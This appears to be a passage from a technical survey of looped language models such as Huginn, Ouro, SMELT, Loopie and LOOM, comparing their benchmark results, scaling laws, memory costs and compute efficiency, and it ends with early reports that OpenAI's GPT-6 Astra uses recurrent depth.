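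The number of useful loops depends on the task. In the paper's curves, HellaSwag is close to its peak after eight loops, while GSM8K and HumanEval keep gaining. The paper's table seems to contradict this, since HellaSwag scores rise from 45.1% after eight loops to 48.7% after 16 and 65.2% after 32. The jump between 16 and 32 loops may come from a change in scoring, because HellaSwag has both a raw score and a higher one that adjusts for answer length. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, and after about 32 loops with 25 or more examples.

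Huginn's GSM8K score rises from zero with one loop to 42.1% with 32, but the model also writes out its solutions. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the answer, and it scored 3.1% with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strict the marking was about the answer's format. Written reasoning also used more computation, since running 256 loops on one token takes only about as much as writing eight tokens with 32 loops each. But answer-only accuracy was no higher with 256 loops than with 32, so there is little reason to expect more loops to close the gap.

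Huginn was not trained to use its loops in place of written steps. LOTUS, whose loops are trained to predict the tokens of a written solution, nearly matched written reasoning on the same kind of problem.

### Ouro against models two to three times its size

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a ByteDance-led team, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as much text as Huginn. Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their whole stack of layers four times. The team started with eight loops, but training became unstable.

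The Ouro paper compares Ouro with ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The table shows the comparison with Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 62.5% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 53.5% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
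| GSM8K | 78.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 25.8% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 66.5% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

Ouro performs about as well as models roughly three times its size, except on MATH-500, where it scores much higher. None of the other models was trained on Ouro's data, which included many worked solutions in the last stage of training. The paper also has no non-looped model of Ouro's size trained on the same data at this scale, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from looping.

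Later tests found much lower MATH-500 scores for the same 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) measured 64.2%. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured 59.6%, compared with 63.0% for Qwen3-4B. Across the second paper's five maths tests, Ouro averaged 67.4% and Qwen3-4B 66.3%. Ouro no longer has a big lead, but this is still a good result for a model with about a third of the parameters.

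The Ouro team also trained versions that write out their reasoning. The smaller one beat Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, 65.0% to 61.3%, but lost to it on AIME 2025, 46.3% to 51.3%. The larger one trailed Qwen3-8B by 8 points on AIME 2024 and 16 points on AIME 2025.

Small controlled experiments suggest that loops help a model combine what it has learned but don't increase how much it can store. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained models to memorise made-up biographies, and found that they stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. On nested arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% when its layers were run once and 92.2% when they were run four times. A model with 12 different layers, which does the same amount of computation as the looped model, scored 34.8%. The 12-layer model scored 94.4% on problems with up to 16 operations, so it might have caught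 up with more training.

### Returns from each loop

Ouro can run with any number of loops, although it trained with four:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base model, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| 1.4B with written reasoning, AIME 2025 | 0.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| 2.6B with written reasoning, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

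Running a fourth loop increases computation by a third over three loops and raises scores by one to three points. The very low scores with one loop make looping look more valuable than it is, because an ordinary model of the same size would have learned to do all its computation in one pass.

LoopCoder-v2, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, peaked even earlier. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained four versions on the same 18 trillion tokens, each with a different number of loops. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects.

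| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0% | 64.4% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.4% | 35.4% | 28.6% | 24.5% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.0% | 46.5% | 36.9% | 34.3% |

The second loop brings a large gain, but the collapse after it is probably due more to this design than to looping in general. In an ordinary looped model, a token can't start its second loop until it has finished the first. LoopCoder-v2 avoids the wait by giving each token the previous loop's result for the token before it, so several loops can run at once. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that the resulting mismatch stayed about the same size in every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrank. Ouro and Huginn don't shift their tokens this way, and Ouro kept improving up to about three or four loops and Huginn up to about 32.

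### More loops than in training

Unlike writing out more steps, running more loops usually doesn't help Ouro solve hard problems. Yang, Han and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on GSM8K with four loops and 58.2% with eight.

They explain the drop by treating the loops as a system that moves from one state to the next,

$h^{(t+1)} = \Phi(h^{(t)})$

where $\Phi$ is one run of the block. Ideally the state settles at a point where another loop changes nothing. It will return to that point after a small disturbance if

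$\rho(J) < 1$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\Phi$ at the point and $\rho(J)$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly speaking, each loop then shrinks small errors instead of enlarging them. In small models trained to add four-digit numbers, one common way of placing the normalisation layers let the hidden states grow without limit. Another kept them bounded, but they settled in states that gave wrong answers. Varying the number of loops in training, as Huginn does, helped without curing either problem.

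The paper's method, STARS, also penalises large values of $\rho(J)$. After fine-tuning with it, Ouro averaged 74.2% over the five maths tests with four loops and 65.6% with eight. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 70.5% and 53.0%. STARS improved accuracy at both loop counts and reduced the drop between them, but eight loops still scored lower than four and took twice as much compute.

Some other models do better when run with more loops than they were trained with. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a model trained with up to three loops that gained half a point on average when run with four. On the two hardest tests, AIME 2025 and 2026, it lost about two points, and a version trained with four loops did about five points better. *dLoop* (2026) presents a looped diffusion model, which refines many words together instead of writing them in order. It was trained with up to three extra loops and stayed about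 as accurate with four or five.

Extra loops can help a model solve harder problems than those in training when the task follows a simple repeated procedure. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a block trained with three loops on paths of four points handled paths of 16 points with six loops, but failed with fewer or more loops. Whether extra loops help also depends partly on chance in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that on binary addition, some training runs produced models that added much longer numbers than they had trained on, while others produced models that failed on numbers only slightly longer.

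### Early exit and the cache

Many tokens are easy to predict, so a looped model could save time by running fewer loops on them. Ouro has a gate that estimates after each loop whether to stop. On MMLU, the best version of the gate reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% with all four loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report this saving only in loops and give no running times.

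Mishra and colleagues, at Qualcomm, point out that Ouro's early exit saves no computation in practice. If one token stops after two loops and a later token runs all four, the later token needs fourth-loop entries in the KV cache for every token before it. Ouro's code therefore runs all four loops on every token, regardless of the gate's output.

The remedy is to let the later token use the deepest cache entry that exists, as Huginn's early stopping already did. This works on Ouro without retraining and cuts computation and cache by up to 30%. With it, the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 62.3% over six tests using 2.83 loops per token, compared with 62.1% for four loops. But running exactly three loops on every token gave 61.8%, so most of the saving doesn't require a gate. The gate also isn't very selective, since almost no tokens stopped after one loop and most stopped at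 the same depth as the token before.

*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that Huginn's accuracy collapses when the model exits early, after only a small share of its 32 loops, because the token being predicted depends on the late loops.

### Time and memory per loop

A loop that repeats $m$ of a model's $N$ layers multiplies the work per token by

$c = (N + m)/N$

and the time rises nearly as much. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added loops with $c$ between 1.25 and 1.29 to existing models. On an H100, a data-centre processor, each token took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, and the number of tokens per second fell by about a fifth.

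Current software makes looped models slower than they need to be. In *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro-1.4B launched 5,689 small operations on the processor for every token, which took 13 milliseconds in total. Merging some of them made the model 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast without changing its output.

Memory was the bigger problem for Huginn. The software reserved 5.41 megabytes of cache per token, and almost half of it stayed empty because the input and output layers run only once. On a high-end gaming card, the cache had room for 1,328 tokens, or two requests at a time. Total output stayed at about 17 tokens per second with either eight or 64 users waiting. Lu, Li and colleagues' combined improvements made serving 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast for Huginn and 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast for Ouro. But even without the empty space,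 Huginn needs 2.79 megabytes per token, or about 11 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens.

Sharing one cache between loops would remove most of this memory use. The Ouro team kept only the last loop's cache while the model wrote its answer, which cut cache memory at that stage by a factor of four. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, and MATH-500 accuracy fell by two points. But Mishra and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the same shortcut drops accuracy to zero on many tests. Training a model to share a cache from the start may be safer. LoopCoder-v2 reuses the first loop's cache and adds a window of 64 recent tokens. According to *LoopKV*, NVIDIA trained its looped model Dory-4B to read the last loop's cache in every loop.

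### More loops or more words

A developer could instead use the same computation for a longer chain of thought. Sukthanker and Cameron compared the two options using Qwen3.5 models. They matched each looped model with an unlooped one that was trained on the same data and could write more tokens for the same number of operations. At 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model averaged 48.0% on GSM8K and MATH-500, against 45.1% for the unlooped one. At 4 and 9 billion, the looped models did no better than the unlooped ones, even when the loop's extra computation was ignored.

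Looping raised the small model's score partly by helping it finish answers that would otherwise have run into the length limit. A rule that forces the model to answer shortly before the limit also does this, without extra loops, and it raised the unlooped twin's score from about 44% to 54%. When both models used the rule, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%. But a larger model is a far better choice if memory allows. The unlooped 4-billion-parameter model scored 83% and took only 1.4 times as long per token as the looped small model.

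These loops had little training, at most half a billion tokens in the main tests. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 3.4 billion tokens to add loops to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As the models wrote up to 16,000 tokens, the ordinary model's accuracy on AIME rose 1.8 points with each doubling of computation. Versions that looped in the style of Ouro and Huginn gained 2.1 to 2.3 points per doubling, but they were less accurate than the ordinary model at equal computation throughout the range.

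The reason seems to be that most tokens don't need a second loop. In the Ouro-style model, the second loop made almost no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens and made it worse for another 22%. You et al. therefore trained a small network alongside the model to determine after each loop whether a token gets another. With at most two loops, this version, TaH2, used 1.21 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model, compared with 1.91 times for the Ouro-style one. It gained 2.7 points per doubling. Once the ordinary model had stopped improving with longer answers, TaH2 was about 3.4 points more accurate for the same amount of computation.

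That is the best evidence so far that some loops help more than the words they replace. It comes from a small model that solves only about one AIME problem in six, although You et al. report that the gains continue at 4 and 8 billion parameters. In these two studies, the only model that looped throughout pretraining had 113 million parameters, so the results might differ for larger models that had much longer to learn to use their loops.

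## Looped models against ordinary ones at equal compute

Developers who train a model from scratch can use their compute to run the same layers several times or to train an ordinary model with more layers. Many claims for looped models ignore this choice because they compare models of equal size. In *Parcae*, for example, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model with 770 million parameters that scored 25.1 on Core, a set of 22 language tasks, while their ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.4. But the looped model ran its middle third eight times, so each token went through 3.3 times as many layers as in an ordinary model of the same size. It therefore did roughly twice as much arithmetic per token as the larger model.

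Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Loop the Loopies!* that, for the same N-fold increase in training compute, a model with N times the parameters usually beats one that loops N times.

At equal compute, we would expect an ordinary model to do at least as well as a looped one, because its extra parameters only add possibilities. An ordinary model with four separate blocks could learn the same weights in all four and behave exactly like one block run four times, or it could learn four different blocks. A looped model can still do better if looping makes a good solution easier to find in training, or if the developer uses the saved parameters elsewhere in the model.

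### What a second pass is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) measured the disadvantage directly by training 116 small models on web text, with training budgets that varied by a factor of about 50. Every model applied a layer to each token 20 times. The first two and last two layers ran once, and the 16 layer applications in between used either 16 different layers or a smaller block that looped. Adding loops therefore reduced the number of parameters but left computation per token and the KV cache about the same.

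They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$

$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number in the loop, $r$ the number of loops and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much looping helps. It would be 0 if running a block again added nothing, and 1 if it were as good as adding a new block. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

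| Loops | Layers in the loop | Parameters, compared with the ordinary model | Multiplier on the looped parameters ($r^{0.46}$) | Extra loss at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 1 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 61% | 1.38 | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 41% | 1.89 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 31% | 2.60 | 0.09–0.12 |

An extra loss of 0.06 means the looped model gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. The gap did not close with more compute. In a separate test with about 20 times the largest budget, the loss of a model with four loops was still 0.061 higher.

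People sometimes quote a gain of 1.38 times for running layers twice. The figure matches $2^{0.46}$ and very probably comes from this law, but it applies only to the layers inside the loop. In the two-loop model here, four layers run once and eight run twice, so the gain for the whole model is $(4 + 8 \times 1.38)/12$, or about 1.25. Running it takes 20 layer applications instead of 12, or 1.67 times the compute. With four loops, a model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

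The exponent $\varphi$ depends on the design and the training method. When Schwethelm and colleagues added hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information from one loop to the next, $\varphi$ rose to 0.65. At that value, looping twice would have the same effect as multiplying the looped parameters by 1.57. The two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary one at some compute budgets. However, the ordinary model had no hyperconnections, which might have improved it too.

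Truncated backpropagation had the opposite effect. This common shortcut, which Huginn and Parcae both use, adjusts the weights using only the last few loops. It lowered $\varphi$ to 0.38, so each loop was worth less. The models still reached a lower loss, because the shortcut used about 30% less training compute per token, which let them train on more text within the same compute budget. A change to a looped model can therefore lower its loss without making the loops more useful.

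Some other ordinary-width designs have done better at equal compute. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, describes results for Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a small network chooses how many passes each token gets. An ordinary transformer was best at 135 million parameters. At larger sizes the looped design matched it and often beat it, mainly at the smaller training budgets, though several curves were very close at the largest budget. Skipping passes on some tokens also let the looped model train on more text for the same compute.

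### Equal compute, parameters and memory

In the experiments that Schwethelm and colleagues call iso-depth, the looped model always had fewer parameters, so its higher loss could come from having fewer parameters rather than from a weakness in looping. In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tried to separate these two explanations. They kept computation per token, total parameters and KV cache size nearly equal between looped and ordinary models, and trained both on the same text.

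A looped mixture-of-experts model can closely match an ordinary one in computation, parameters and cache size. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts adds parameters but very little computation. One of the ordinary models had 12 layers, vectors 1,280 numbers wide and 192 experts per layer. The looped version ran the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications in total. To offset the extra computation, the team narrowed the vectors to 1,056. That also made each expert smaller, so they raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the parameter count. They also changed the size and grouping of the attention heads to bring the cache close to its original size. The looped model ended up with 2.9% more computation per token, 0.4% more parameters and a cache within 4% of the original.

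The team repeated the comparison at four model sizes and four levels of sparsity, which is the share of the model that stays inactive for a given token. The largest models had 54 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and back, and used 1.6 billion for each token. They trained on up to 215 billion tokens. The looped model had a lower loss at every size and sparsity.

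To express this as a compute saving, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each design and calculated how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the looped model's loss. The table gives the saving from looping, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute of the looped model | 85% sparse | 95% sparse | 97% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ operations | 10.0% (1–22) | 7.8% (3–15) | 6.8% (4–14) |
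| $10^{21}$ operations | 18.0% (8–28) | 15.8% (10–25) | 14.7% (8–25) |
| $10^{22}$ operations, extrapolated | 23.5% (8–42) | 20.9% (0–48) | 19.6% (0–51) |

The headline range of 6.8% to 18.0% comes from the first two rows. The saving seems to grow with compute, because the part of the loss that training can remove falls slightly faster for the looped models. But the intervals are wide, and in two of the three extrapolated cases they reach zero. The largest training runs used about $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the team says that predicting results at $10^{25}$ would require experiments at that scale.

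These savings are measured in arithmetic operations rather than running time. A narrower model with more layer applications must do more work in sequence, and a processor may run it less efficiently. The paper does not match the models' running times and mentions this as a limitation.

Two other mixture-of-experts studies, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues summarise, fit the idea that the missing parameters matter. One matched compute and cache but not parameters, and its looped model had a higher loss than the ordinary model. The other, LoopMoE, matched compute and parameters but let the cache grow. Its looped models did better than the ordinary ones on eight of nine tests at 3 billion parameters and on all nine at 9 billion.

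### Lower loss and better reasoning

A lower loss means better prediction averaged over all tokens, most of which require little reasoning. The differences are also small. In a version of the 12-layer comparison at 85% sparsity, looping reduced the loss from 1.9445 to 1.9257, which means the model gave the correct token about 2% more probability on average. A gain that small could come from slightly better grammar as easily as from better logic.

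The SMELT team therefore tested the models on other tasks. The looped model scored higher on Core in 83 of 96 matched pairs. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored higher in 29 of the 30 pairs in which the ordinary model was clearly better than guessing. The team then used the ordinary models to estimate the expected score at each level of loss. The looped models exceeded this estimate by an average of 0.9 points on Core and 1.3 on MMLU. At the largest size, they exceeded it by 1.9 points on symbolic problems, the category closest to formal reasoning.

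At a budget of $10^{21}$ operations and 95% sparsity, looping saved 20.4% of training compute for predicting code and 14.8% for ordinary web text. Over 16 tasks, the looped models were 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 1.9 points more accurate when it contained one.

One experiment gives a possible reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the model four solved examples, then had it close a sequence of nested brackets. They looked at the attention head that mattered most for the task. Attention heads are the units that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. On the first pass, this head put 60% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which contains nothing useful, and 24% on the answers in the examples. On the second pass, it put 2% on the marker and 85% on the answers. A second pass may thus let the model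 look up relevant information after the first has identified what is relevant. The team has not shown that this shift in attention causes the better scores.

None of these tests requires the model to write a long solution, so they can't show whether a looped model needs fewer written steps or can solve harder problems with the same number. They also cover only pretrained models. Reasoning models are trained further on problems with checkable answers, which might enlarge the advantage or remove it. The 6.8% to 18% saving is in training. The two designs use the same computation per token, so generating an answer of a given length should take about the same computation with either.

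Schwethelm and colleagues also tested looped and ordinary models on maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, but found no consistent difference beyond the variation between training runs. Their models were probably too small, and trained on too little mathematics, for these tests to distinguish the two types.

### A looped model against one twice its size

The clearest split between reasoning and knowledge comes from Meta. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters and up to eight loops. They found that a power law like the iso-depth one is too optimistic about large numbers of loops. In their formula, the benefit has a ceiling:

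$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{act}} + \kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}} \left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of parameters an ordinary model would need for the same loss, $N_{\text{act}}$ the number of active parameters, $N_{\text{loop}}$ the number in the loop and $R$ the number of loops. The gain has a ceiling of $\kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}$, however often the block runs, and $\kappa_2$ determines how many loops it takes to get close to that ceiling. Chen and colleagues fitted the formulas to models without experts that looped up to eight times, then used the formulas to predict the loss with 16 loops. The average error was 0.009 for the formula with the ceiling and 0.031 for the power law.

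More experts raise the ceiling, according to the fitted law. An ordinary layer uses the same weights on every pass, but a router can send a token to different experts on the second pass, so the looped model can use parameters that it didn't use on the first.

In a larger test, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a looped model using equal compute. The ordinary model had 2.9 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active, and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The looped model had 1.3 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens.

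| | Ordinary, 2.9B | Looped, 1.3B, run with 4 loops | Looped, 1.3B, run with 5 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per token in use | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 29.8% | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 42.9% | 41.5% | 41.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2% | 46.7% | 46.9% |

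The looped model did as well as the larger one on the two reasoning tests, with less than half the parameters. It was more than three points behind on average and almost 13 points behind on factual questions. This fits the Ouro team's small experiments, in which loops helped models combine facts but not store more of them. The looped model was also trained on only half as much text, which may explain part of the gap in knowledge.

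The ordinary model is the better choice here, except in how much memory its weights need. It took the same amount of computation to train, uses less per token and has a higher average score. Similarly, for a training budget of $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations and weights stored at four bits each, the law predicts that two loops are best if the weights have to fit into 3 gigabytes. With 10 gigabytes, it predicts that a larger model with more experts and no loops is best.

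That last recommendation seems to conflict with SMELT, where the two-loop model did better even though the ordinary model had as many parameters. To offset the compute used by the extra pass, Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the model narrower and add experts, while Chen and colleagues keep the model's shape and train it on less text. Chen and colleagues also count an extra loop as worthwhile only if it reduces the predicted loss by more than the law's typical error, so their rule could miss a small benefit.

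### Loopie and Nanbeige4.2-3B

Gao and colleagues at IQuest Research compared their looped model, Loopie, with a much larger ordinary model than most such comparisons use. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. The ordinary model, their own version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active. They trained both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, but it overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead for the rest of the comparison.

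Loopie runs each layer twice in a row, whereas Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B go through the whole stack of layers and then start again. In a test with a smaller Loopie, running the whole model twice gave better scores early on, but the layer-by-layer version overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens. Repeating each layer immediately also makes it easier to spread a large model over many processors, because the data doesn't have to travel through all of them twice.

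Gao and colleagues matched the models on training time rather than arithmetic. They first replaced the ordinary model's 48 layers with 24 layers that each run twice. Their software stores the intermediate results needed for training once per layer, however often the layer runs. Halving the number of layers therefore freed enough memory to process twice as many sequences at once, which uses the processors more efficiently. Because this made training faster, they enlarged the looped model to 27 layers with wider vectors, so that each training step took as long as the ordinary model's.

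By the paper's own estimate, Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers as the ordinary model, so its better result is not evidence that looping gets more out of each operation. The comparison is still fair for training, where developers pay for processor time. But the benefit depends on memory being the bottleneck. On processors with more memory, the ordinary model might also be able to handle twice as many sequences at once. Loopie also still does the extra arithmetic when people use it.

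The comparison is also weak evidence about reasoning, because Gao and colleagues report an average of eight tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, with no mathematics or programming. They repeated the comparison with four smaller pairs, in which the ordinary models had 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and Loopie did better each time. The finished model does well on reasoning tests, but by then it had been trained on 2 trillion more tokens of instruction and reasoning data and with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from those scores how much the loops contributed.

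Nanbeige4.2-3B is evidence that looping works over a very long training run, but not that it is the best use of the compute. The Nanbeige LLM Lab, part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, trained the model on 28 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Ouro. The base model scored 92.7% on GSM8K and 63.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its non-looped predecessor of the same size scored 85.9% and 47.6%. But the lab also used more and better training data, and *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* doesn't compare the model with an ordinary one trained on the new data with the same compute.

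The lab reports that training with loops from the start worked much better than adding them to a finished model. This may partly explain why the loops that Sukthanker and Cameron added to existing Qwen models helped so little. The lab also found that sharing one KV cache between the two passes halved the cache but lost some of the improvement, so the released model keeps separate caches. It says that two passes retain about 75% of the "token efficiency" of a standard transformer, but it doesn't define the term, so the figure can't be compared with the 1.38 from the iso-depth law.

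### Where the studies agree

The table lists the comparisons at equal training cost, together with *Looping Beyond Twice*, which introduces a design called LOOM.

| Study or model | Who ran it | Largest ordinary model in the comparison | What was equal | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iso-depth law | Academics without a model of their own to promote | About 1.6B | Training compute, cache | Higher loss |
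| Parcae | Its developers | 370M | Training compute, parameters | Lower loss |
| SMELT | Its developers | 54B (1.6B active) | Compute per token, text, parameters, cache | Lower loss |
| Meta's looped model | Its developers | 2.9B (0.6B active) | Training compute | Level on reasoning, lower overall |
| Loopie | Its developers | 30B (3B active) | Training time, text | Higher average score |
| LOOM | Its developers | 700M | Compute per token (roughly), text, parameters | Lower loss |

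Looping does best when the parameters it frees are used for extra experts, and worst when the looped model is left with fewer parameters. Studies that test reasoning or structured text separately from factual knowledge find that looping helps less with factual knowledge. Across the studies, each extra loop adds less than the one before.

The people who designed the looped models ran all the comparisons that favour looping. They had more reason to tune their own design than to improve the ordinary model, and the gains are small enough that uneven tuning could matter. SMELT provides the strongest evidence because its team also searched for the ordinary model's best depth and reported the uncertainty in the savings. The iso-depth law comes from the most neutral team, but its models did not use mixture-of-experts, unlike most of the largest current models.

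### Whether two loops will remain the best number

SMELT, Loopie and Nanbeige4.2-3B all settled on two passes. SMELT compared one to four passes through the middle layers, narrowing the model each time to keep the compute equal. The loss was 1.9445 with one pass, 1.9257 with two, 1.9385 with three and 1.9360 with four. Three or four passes were still better than one, but the team trained each version only once, so the differences between two, three and four are not very secure. The test used only a small model, at the lowest of the three high sparsity levels. Chen and colleagues' law predicts that higher sparsity and larger training budgets favour more passes, so the best number could be higher for the models that a large developer would train.

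Gao and colleagues also found that looping helped most at two passes. The Nanbeige lab reports that further passes gave only small gains, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Some of this is unavoidable, because each pass takes about as much compute as the last and adds less, but the instability might be fixable.

Parcae is a looped model that, like Huginn, feeds the original input back in at every loop. Prairie and colleagues found that training tended to break down when the part of the update that carries the old state forward could enlarge it, because the state then grew with every loop. They constrained this part so that it always shrinks the old state. The resulting model trained successfully at five times the highest learning rate at which an unmodified looped model could be trained.

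Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters in this design and varied how they divided the training compute between loops and text. Their fits imply that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best average number of loops rose from two at the smallest compute budget to ten at the largest, which was 64 times as large. At the largest budget, the looped model scored 16.2 on Core and an ordinary model with the same number of parameters scored 15.0. At some of the smaller budgets, the ordinary model scored higher on Core despite its higher loss.

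But this number of loops is best for a model of fixed size. At the largest budget, an ordinary model with 140 million parameters trains on roughly 500 tokens per parameter, whereas the most efficient use of compute is usually estimated at about 20. A developer with that budget would normally choose a larger model. Parcae's result is therefore most relevant to phones and other devices with little memory. It doesn't conflict with the iso-depth law, in which ordinary models can use the same compute for more parameters.

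*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) challenges the two-loop rule more directly. It gives two reasons why extra passes stop helping in mixture-of-experts models. The updates from each pass add up until the hidden state becomes unstable, and the router keeps choosing much the same experts, so later passes repeat earlier work. The paper's design, LOOM, scales down the updates, mixes the original input back in at every pass, gives each pass its own router and carries forward a running average of earlier attention results.

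These changes let a model use many more loops. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In a model with about 350 million parameters, three plain loops gave a perplexity of 23.75, worse than the 20.07 of the model without loops, and six made training collapse. LOOM reached 14.80 with nine loops, but it used far more compute than the model without loops.

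He and colleagues also compared different numbers of loops at nearly equal compute, using a model with 700 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. To offset the compute of the extra loops, they reduced the number of experts that each token uses.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per token | 26 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Relative compute per token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
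| Perplexity | 18.36 | 17.37 | 16.58 | 16.54 | 16.57 |
| Average accuracy on seven tests | 38.8% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

Four loops clearly beat two at equal compute. Five loops had the lowest perplexity, but they used 7% more compute than four for almost no benefit. The gain in accuracy over the model without loops, however, was only 0.7 points.

The ordinary model may also have been a weak baseline. It had only 10 layers and ran 26 of its 80 experts for every token, a much larger share than in SMELT's sparse models. An ordinary model with 20 or 40 different layers and fewer experts per token could have used the same compute, but He and colleagues don't report one. Some of LOOM's gain could therefore come from extra depth, which a model can have without looping. The models also differed in KV cache size, since four loops need about four times as much cache as one.

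The second problem that He and colleagues identify, repeated experts, may be less serious in very sparse models. In SMELT, where both passes shared a router, the second pass reused nearly all of a token's eight experts when there were few to choose from, but only two or three at 97% sparsity. Adding experts might therefore be enough to make a third or fourth pass useful. The most informative next experiment would apply LOOM's changes to a large, sparse model and hold compute, parameters and cache equal, as SMELT did. If four passes still beat two, the current preference for two would seem to result from how developers have trained looped models so far.

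## What OpenAI's Astra does and does not show

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, is reportedly a looped model. If that is right, a leading developer has decided that looping is worth using, and Astra is far more capable than any looped model in the published research. But OpenAI has said very little about the design, and the public figures on Astra's efficiency compare it with models that differ from it in many ways besides looping.

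### Reports and confirmation

The technology news site The Information first reported the story on 1 September, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth. The Information also reported that the technique was similar to Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible, according to a forum post from the next day, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*.

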